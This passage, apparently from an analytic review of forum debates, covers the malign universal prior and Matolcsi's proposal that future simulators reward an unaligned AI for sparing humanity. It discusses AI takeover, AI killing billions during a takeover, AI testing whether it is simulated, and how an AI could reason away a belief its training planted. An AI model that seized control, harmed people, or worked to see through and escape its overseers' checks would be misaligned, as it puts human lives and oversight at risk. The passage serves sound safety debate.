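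One commenter found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this kind and suggested that an AI should stop and consult people when its motives conflict. The reviewer replied that an AI that stopped at every slight conflict would never do anything, but that if it ignored slight conflicts, the simulation hypothesis would win because it explains so many extra bits.

This reply assumes that the AI chooses between hypotheses by counting bits. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post thinks that an advanced AI developed from language models could dismiss manipulative simulators much as people do. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", and he isn't sure that the question matters for AI safety. Matolcsi's Oracle doesn't need the universal prior, but its confidence that it is in a simulation, and about what its simulators want, must be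 high enough to outweigh ordinary evidence about wars and presidents.

### Changing the prior

The speed prior is one of several proposals that would reduce the simulators' weight. It penalizes programs in proportion to the logarithm of their running time, so a program that takes a trillion times as long as another loses 40 bits relative to it. This should favour a program that models only the camera and its surroundings over one that evolves a civilization first. But *Some problems with making induction benign* warns that a short, fast program might reason abstractly about simulators without simulating them. A commenter asked how such a program could know what the simulators would output. It might have to make a rough guess, and it would lose weight whenever it guessed wrong.

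Xu also considers choosing the universal machine at random, for example by making it depend on very precise historical data. Simulators who couldn't reproduce those data wouldn't know which version of the prior to target, so they would lose the advantage of concentrating on versions that favour them. This protection fails if simulators have enough computing power to reproduce the history exactly, or if groups in different universes coordinate to cover many versions.

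Another approach is to give the predictor the information that only the simulators had, namely that it is a physical device whose predictions someone uses. Naturalized induction would do this. But aliens could then build devices of the same kind. Suppose people want to predict what someone will write after thinking in a sealed room for a year. Aliens could give many identical devices the same data up to that point, followed by a message of their own. Most devices with those data would then belong to the aliens, so the human device would predict the aliens' message. Checking for signs of a simulation wouldn't help, because the aliens could use real planets as "zoos" that resemble Earth, with tiny machines influencing the person in the room.

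One possible answer is to give a device more weight if its predictions affect more of the universe, since a zoo planet presumably affects less than the real Earth. But this requires knowing which parts of the universe matter before making any predictions about it. If the measure of importance overvalued some region, the aliens could give their zoo planets access to that region.

A commenter proposed combining two measures. First, the AI could refer to its own source code using few bits, so a program that searches for where this code runs would be short. That should bring the true explanation's weight close to that of the simulators' explanation, although the simulators' copies of the AI run the same code. Second, the AI would learn what people want mainly from periods on which the competing explanations agree. The simulators have to predict accurately until late in the process to keep their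 weight, so the AI could learn people's shorter-term aims before then. It would learn much less about what people want in the distant future.

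## Proposals to make an unaligned AI spare humanity

Shortly before he described the Oracle, Matolcsi wrote *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, which turns the ideas of Nelson and Bostrom into a detailed plan for humans to protect themselves using simulations. Soares, who had already written against such plans, argued with him at length in the comments.

### Ten planets for leaving people alone

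Matolcsi imagines that humanity builds a superintelligent AI that shares its values and then settles a large part of the universe. He wants this AI to use a small share of its resources to simulate societies that are about to build a superintelligent AI. In each simulation, an unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what its makers wanted, takes over the world, and the simulators watch what it does next. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, they could let life evolve on real planets and watch those with tiny robots.

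The AI earns a reward if it does three things:

1. It makes sure that nobody builds another dangerous AI, without otherwise harming people.
2. It changes its own code so that it and its successors will never harm people, and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
3. After that, it interferes only as much as it must to stop humanity from destroying itself.

The simulators then reveal themselves and give the AI planets in their own universe, which it may use as it likes as long as it doesn't torture anyone. Matolcsi lists what he would pay if the decision were his:

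| What the AI does | What its copy receives |
|---|---|
| Leaves people alone and binds itself to keep doing so | 10 planets, minus a share for anyone it killed while taking over |
| Also improves life on Earth in ways that people there don't object to | Up to 10 more planets |
| Kills many people but leaves some alive and free for good | At least 2 planets |
| Kills everyone but runs conscious copies of their minds | 2 planets |
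| Harms people without doing any of this, or tests whether it is in a simulation before it binds itself | At best, a server to run on |

An AI that takes over the real Earth can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. By sparing the Earth, it loses one planet if it is in base reality and gains ten if it is a simulated copy. It can still take the rest of the universe.

Matolcsi adds a rule so that the plan doesn't encourage AIs to take over. If a simulated AI is capable of scheming but lets its developers correct its goals, the simulators save the code it had before the correction. They later revive that version and reward it at least as much as they would reward an AI that takes over and then hands power to a successor that shares human values.

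### Binding before finding out

The order of events matters because even very advanced simulators may be able to fool only a young AI. An AI that has just taken over one planet sees little of the universe. Once it has built far more intelligent successors or sent probes to other stars, it may be able to work out whether its world is real.

If the simulators let the AI wait until it knew whether it was simulated, every simulated copy would spare the simulated humans and collect ten planets. The original would know that it was not simulated and would turn the Earth into paperclips. The simulators would have rewarded good behaviour in all their simulations without saving anyone outside them.

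The simulators therefore treat any attempt to test whether the world is simulated as a refusal. Until the AI has changed its code, it may not build successors that could see through the simulation, begin large-scale space travel or run computations that need very large amounts of computing power. It therefore has to choose while it is still unsure whether it is simulated. In base reality, it will become more confident that its world is real as it spreads through space, but by then it can no longer harm the people on Earth.

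This requires the AI to make a change to itself that lasts through every later improvement, which is a version of the alignment problem that its makers failed to solve. Matolcsi would let it take as long as it needs. He thinks the AI would lose little by waiting, because any sensible AI would want to solve this problem before building successors smarter than itself. But an AI that couldn't solve it would have to choose between staying as it is and giving up the reward.

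### What Soares had already ruled out

Nate Soares (writing as So8res) objected in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022) to the idea that AIs with a sophisticated decision theory would be friendly to everyone. One example he gave of this idea was a suggestion on Twitter that a paperclip maximizer might leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons.

Matolcsi accepts several of the essay's arguments but thinks they apply only to weaker plans. Soares argues that present-day humans can't fool a superintelligence with a simulation. Matolcsi agrees, but his simulators are the distant descendants of people who succeeded, and they have superintelligent help.

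Soares also argues that an AI gains nothing if people reward it with resources it gave them. If an AI hands over a tenth of the universe, people might promise to spend part of it on simulations that reward such generosity. But even if they turned the whole tenth into paperclips, the AI would only get back what it gave away. In Matolcsi's proposal, the reward comes from worlds in which humans solved the alignment problem without the AI's help, so it is a net gain for an AI that cares about paperclips everywhere.

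Soares also argues that people don't know how to specify what they want, so a generous AI might still give them something terrible. Matolcsi answers that he wants the AI to leave people alone, not to create an ideal future. He thinks it could work out what that means much as it learned to predict which answers its trainers would approve of. This reply is convincing for such a modest request, but less so for his request that the AI improve the Earth, for which he offers ten extra planets.

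Soares's essay comes closest to Matolcsi's plan when it discusses simulators' motives. Soares grants that some copies of us may be in simulations, but sees no particular reason to expect the simulators to reward an AI for being kind to humans. Matolcsi thinks the descendants of people who survived this period are among the most obvious candidates to simulate it. This weakens the many-simulators objection here but doesn't remove it.

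### Seventy-five coincidences

On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history keeps splitting into branches, and the humans who offer resources to unaligned AIs would live in different branches from the humans who need saving. Soares's most striking objection is that if humans succeed in aligning AI in very few branches, the survivors have very little to offer each of the AIs in the others.

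Soares points out that if someone gives alignment a 20% chance of success, that doesn't mean 20% of branches succeed. Alignment may be either easy enough for a civilization like ours or far too hard, and we don't know which. Nearly all branches succeed in the first case, while in the second nearly all fail and the few exceptions need a long run of luck. Soares suggests that if success took 75 quantum events that could each have gone either way, the survivors would struggle to buy a single star for the others, even if they spent everything they had.

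The arithmetic supports him. The chance that 75 even-odds events all go the right way is 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 1 in 3.8 × 10²². The forum post about karma tests said an AI could reach 10²² stars. If the survivors in one branch gave away all of them, each of the roughly 3.8 × 10²² failed branches would get about a quarter of a star. The table also shows what the survivors could offer if they were willing to give away only one ten-millionth of their resources.

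| Lucky events needed | Share of branches that succeed | Stars per failed branch if survivors pay everything | Stars per failed branch if they pay one ten-millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | About 10¹⁹ | About a trillion |
| 30 | 1 in a billion | About 9 trillion | About 930,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | About 9 million | About 0.9 |
| 75 | 1 in 3.8 × 10²² | About 0.26 | Practically none |

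Matolcsi doubts that success is anywhere near that rare. He also argues that the survivors could come from any civilization similar enough to ours that his proposal is evidence of what its people would do, even one on a branch that split from ours 200 years ago. Over that time, quantum events could have changed who was born and how well people prepared for AI.

He and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who joined the discussion, also argued that Soares's figure conflicts with Soares's choice of work. Greenblatt supposed that Soares was 35 and that his existence lowered the chance of an AI takeover by one in ten billion. If it lowered the chance by much less, Soares might do more good in another field. Whether he was born depended on tiny physical events 35 years earlier. Quantum luck since then could therefore change the share of successful branches by about one in ten billion, which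 is far more than 2⁻⁷⁵.

Soares replied that it makes sense to work on a problem when you don't know whether it is hopeless, even if physics has already settled the answer. That is a good defence of his work, but it doesn't show that lucky branches are as rare as he suggested. In later comments, he agreed that 75 lucky events would very likely be enough if they could start 50 years ago. His best guess was that they wouldn't be enough starting today, though he said he hadn't thought about it in detail. He also explained that 2⁻⁷⁵ was the point at which survivors would no longer have enough resources to trade for a star, not an estimate of humanity's chances.

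It is still unclear who would want to give up resources to save us. People in a branch that split off last year would remember us and might think of us as themselves, but if we were doomed last year, nearly all of them died too. Survivors are more common in branches that split off a century ago, but they would be strangers to us and would have many other lost worlds to save. Matolcsi notes that having more worlds to save doesn't matter if the number of survivors grows in proportion. The plan then depends on whether these strangers care enough to help.

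Whether an AI accepts the survivors' offer also depends on its decision rule. If it learns that alignment was too hard for nearly every civilization like ours and updates on this, the offer is worth very little to it. An updateless AI might still follow the policy that looked best before it learned this, when it gave humans a 20% chance of solving alignment. One commenter argued that many AIs would trade on that basis. Soares was more doubtful, because an AI can usually do better by thinking further about whether an offer is any good.

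### Finding the right AI to pay

Survivors also don't know which AI killed the people in other branches. Soares pointed out that one AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible goals, giving ten planets to an AI with each goal would take about 10³¹ planets, far more than anyone could reach.

Matolcsi replies that no single branch has to compensate every AI. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely goals, and humans succeed in half of all branches. In each of those branches, they pick one goal at random and devote ten planets to it. The paperclip maximizer rules 1 in 2,000 branches and gives up one planet in each. Humans pick paperclips in another 1 in 2,000, and it gains ten planets in each. With a million goals, both fractions would be 1,000 times smaller, and the deal would be just as good.

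Soares answered that the survivors would have to pick from the goals of AIs that really exist. He compared this to a gas released long ago from the corner of a box. An arrangement of the particles that looks plausible today is easy to describe, but one that would return to the corner if time ran backwards is extremely hard to describe. Similarly, survivors might imagine a huge number of plausible civilizations that no branch contains. If each real civilization were hidden among 2⁵⁰ imaginary ones, its AI would receive about one part in 10¹⁵ of the payments.

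Matolcsi thought this objection ignored the AI's own uncertainty. Suppose half of all civilizations succeed, and each of those runs two simulations in which an AI takes over. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so an AI that knows only this should be two-thirds confident that it is simulated. It then learns the strength of gravity on its planet, how many eyes its makers have, and their names. A civilization running a simulation may have invented these details, but the AI can't tell whether they are more typical of reality or of simulations, so learning them shouldn't change its credence.

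The two agreed to bet $100 on what a panel of judges would decide. While they were working out the terms in private, Soares changed his mind. He accepted that survivors could find real examples by waiting for alien civilizations in their own part of the universe to build dangerous AIs. He also accepted that an AI should take the offer even if most of the simulated civilizations were imaginary, as long as it couldn't tell which ones were. He called one of his earlier arguments "straightforwardly incorrect".

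Soares didn't accept the plan as a whole. He argued that if simulators can use real alien civilizations, they don't need to hide. They could openly buy an AI's makers from it for one star and give those people another, instead of secretly watching the AI and giving it two stars for leaving one to its makers. An AI that expected such buyers would have a reason to keep a record of the people it killed. Soares therefore thinks of the arrangement as a sale to aliens, some of whom might be kind while others might want human minds for their own purposes. He still tells people to expect oblivion, but he conceded that the share of aliens who would buy them under something like a mutual agreement isn't vanishingly small.

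Matolcsi would keep the hidden simulations as well. An AI that expected only open offers might explore the universe, find no friendly aliens and conclude that nobody would reward it. It could not get this reassurance if it had to commit itself before exploring. His proposed rewards also discourage the kind of sale Soares describes, since an AI that keeps only copies of people's minds receives two planets instead of ten.

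### An insurance pool

Greenblatt suggested thinking of the compensation as insurance. If civilizations on three planets each have an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI, they could agree that those that keep control will compensate the AIs that take over elsewhere for sparing their makers. The agreement would lower each civilization's chance of dying from 50% to 12.5%, because they would die only if all three lost control.

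Soares objected that the failures probably aren't independent. If alignment is too hard for one such civilization, it may be too hard for all of them, and then the chance of dying stays at 50%. Competent civilizations might also refuse to join. He compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a large tumour who asks healthy strangers to share the cost of cancer treatment. The strangers might help him out of charity but wouldn't choose to insure themselves with him.

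Greenblatt answered that everyone could join before finding out how competent they were, just as people can buy health insurance before they start smoking. He thought that even in unusually bad cases, more than one in 1,000 civilizations like ours would keep control, and that these would have enough resources to save the rest. This is plausible if each AI demands only a few planets. But civilizations that turned out to be competent would have to honour an agreement they never literally made, whereas insurers usually pay claims only on policies that people have bought.

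One participant concluded from this that such deals can multiply the benefit of solving alignment, since people who solve it have more to trade with, but can't replace solving it. If every civilization relied on others to compensate its AI, no civilization would be left to do so.

### Would the survivors keep their word?

Even survivors with enough planets to make the trade might prefer to use them for something else. Soares guessed that one large universe full of people would be more than twice as good as two universes half its size. If so, giving up planets in one branch to save people in another would make the total worse.

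Matolcsi grants that the plan is a bad deal for someone who only wants to maximize total happiness, because it gives away ten planets that could hold flourishing lives to save one. But he says that many people think saving the Earth is obviously worth giving up a few distant planets, and that a small part of humanity could provide them. He also criticizes anyone who warns parents that AI will kill their children but wouldn't spend a billionth of humanity's future resources to prevent it.

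Matolcsi's own promise has the same weakness as Nelson's. After a million safe years, he might no longer feel the fear that made the bargain seem worthwhile. One commenter compared his commitment to a child's promise to spend every penny on comic books if he ever gets rich. Matolcsi replied that he was asking for something more like one hundred-millionth of the money, which many adults would spend to please their younger selves. The commenter answered that a future person who values every extra planet equally would find giving up even a tiny fraction a real sacrifice.

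Matolcsi then weakened his promise. One commenter had advised against strong commitments because acausal trade could be dangerous, and Matolcsi agreed that he shouldn't make a blanket promise before people know how to handle blackmail. He now says he will remember how frightening this period was and will support the plan unless someone finds a serious new problem with it. A weaker promise gives the AI less reason to comply, but it may still be enough. If the AI thinks there is only a 50% chance that the simulators would hand over the ten planets, the offer is worth five planets to it, and the credence that it is simulated must be about 17%, rather than 9%, before it gives up one planet.

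Survivors might also find a way to help that takes fewer resources, because it wouldn't require rewarding an AI. Several commenters asked why survivors shouldn't instead simulate people who were about to die, take them out of the simulation and give them good lives. This might satisfy someone who only wants people like us to exist somewhere, but not someone who wants the people on the original Earth to go on living there, which is what Matolcsi's plan is designed to achieve.

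### Delay and deaths during a takeover

Sparing humanity may make the AI lose much more than one planet. Matolcsi used Ord's figures to estimate that the AI would lose at most one part in a hundred million of the reachable universe from a year's delay. He thinks it might lose less, because it may need time to think before launching probes and could build its first factories on Mars.

If eight billion people shared the universe equally, 80 of them would together own one part in a hundred million. An offer ten times as large would require the shares of 800 people. It seems reasonable to expect that 800 people who remembered the danger would volunteer theirs.

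But the rarity of success matters much more when the AI would lose more by sparing humanity. By the budget result, an AI with a linear goal that would lose one part in a hundred million will accept an offer of one part in ten million only if it gives the survivors at least a 9% chance of existing. If success depends on a series of even-odds events all going well, that threshold allows three events but not four. Even if the survivors offered everything they had, the limit would be 26. The plan can therefore work at very long odds if the AI only has to spare a planet, but not if it has to delay for a year. Matolcsi concedes that a success rate of one in a billion would make it hard to compensate the AI for such a delay.

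A year's delay could also endanger the AI. One commenter pointed out that someone might build a rival in that time, or an asteroid might hit the Earth before the AI had spread beyond it. Matolcsi expects the AI to deal with rivals first and spare people once it is secure, so his plan does little to protect people during the takeover.

Under Matolcsi's rule of ten planets minus a share for the dead, an AI that killed one billion of the eight billion people on Earth would lose 1.25 planets of its reward. If killing them raised its chance of controlling a hundred billion billion planets by one in a billion, it would gain a hundred billion planets in expectation. It would therefore kill them unless it was almost certain that it was a copy. Matolcsi agrees with Christiano that an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

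Greenblatt also pointed out that the AI makes its most harmful choices while it is taking over, before it is very good at predicting what distant people will do. If these early choices don't depend on whether the survivors would reward the AI for them, the survivors have no reason to do so. A public commitment that the AI could read about in advance might help, although the comic-book objection would still apply.

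### The people and AIs inside the simulations

If the survivors carried out this plan with a trillion simulations of eight billion people each, they would create 8 × 10²¹ people and put them all through an AI takeover.

Matolcsi proposes that everyone the simulators create should eventually be glad to exist. He would prefer the simulated humans to have no experiences, or to be actors from outside the simulation who agreed to take part. If the AI could tell the difference, the simulators would have to create conscious people and give them an afterlife good enough to make up for their suffering. He acknowledges that some people think no later happiness can compensate for certain harms. They would have reason to reject this version of the plan, however many lives it saved elsewhere.

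Matolcsi accepts that the simulators may have to create conscious AIs. An actor can't play the AI, because the simulators need to see what the AI itself would do. If they simulated only AIs that have no experiences, a conscious AI on the real Earth would know that it was real and could ignore the plan. He also accepts that the simulators would owe something even to conscious AIs that refused to cooperate, which is one reason he would give such an AI a server to run on.

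Matolcsi's rule leaves a gap. An AI might be so miserable that it could never be glad to exist, but still want to fill the universe with paperclips. Decent simulators would refuse to create it, so if it appeared on the real Earth, it could conclude that it wasn't in one of their simulations and kill everyone. Matolcsi thinks this is unlikely, and he would rather accept the risk than let simulators create such beings. An AI could also try to create a miserable being to see whether anyone stopped it, but the rules against testing would cover this.

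Matolcsi is less sure about changing a copy's thoughts. Simulators could make their copies believe that humans had almost no chance of solving alignment. An AI in base reality that reached the same conclusion would have to wonder whether simulators had planted the belief. This could help with the problem of rare survivors, but he doubts that the simulators would have the right to do it.

### Telling the AI, or training it to believe

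Matolcsi wrote his post partly for AIs to read. He hopes an AI will treat it as evidence that people who are unsure about their future make plans like this, and that some will carry them out. Alexey Turchin had earlier written an open message to any future AI, arguing that it had selfish reasons to preserve humanity, one being that it might be in a simulation built to test it.

A message of this kind takes very little effort to write, so it is weak evidence that anyone will reward the AI. One commenter on Matolcsi's post expected an AI to ignore such a message because its training data would contain so much other nonsense. The AI could still check the argument, so the writer's sincerity matters less. A message may be most useful for telling the AI what human simulators would reward, which it would otherwise have to guess.

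Simulation Theology, the engineered worldview from the 2026 proposal, would give an AI the belief directly. An AI that held this belief might behave well even if nobody ran a simulation or set aside a planet. The paper proposes experiments but doesn't report any results from them.

The AI could also learn where the belief came from, since the proposal is public. Suppose training has made it 90% confident that it is simulated, but the arguments it can check support only 5%. If its developers would have given it the belief whether or not it was true, having the belief is no evidence that it is simulated. A careful reasoner would go back to 5%, which is too low to make it give up one planet for ten.

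People don't always reason this way. Someone who learns that they are religious because of how their parents raised them may keep their faith because they have found other reasons for it or because it has become part of what they value. Training might likewise make an AI reluctant to question its worldview. But developers would then have built a powerful system that can't correct one of its most important beliefs, and they would have to hope that this didn't damage its other reasoning. They would also struggle to test whether the training had worked, because a less capable AI might keep the belief only because it hadn't noticed the case against it.

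Matolcsi's plan suggests a more modest use for such a belief, which would only have to last until the AI had bound itself not to harm people. But an AI able to permanently change its own goals could probably also examine its beliefs, and it would have good reason to examine this one before making a change it couldn't undo.
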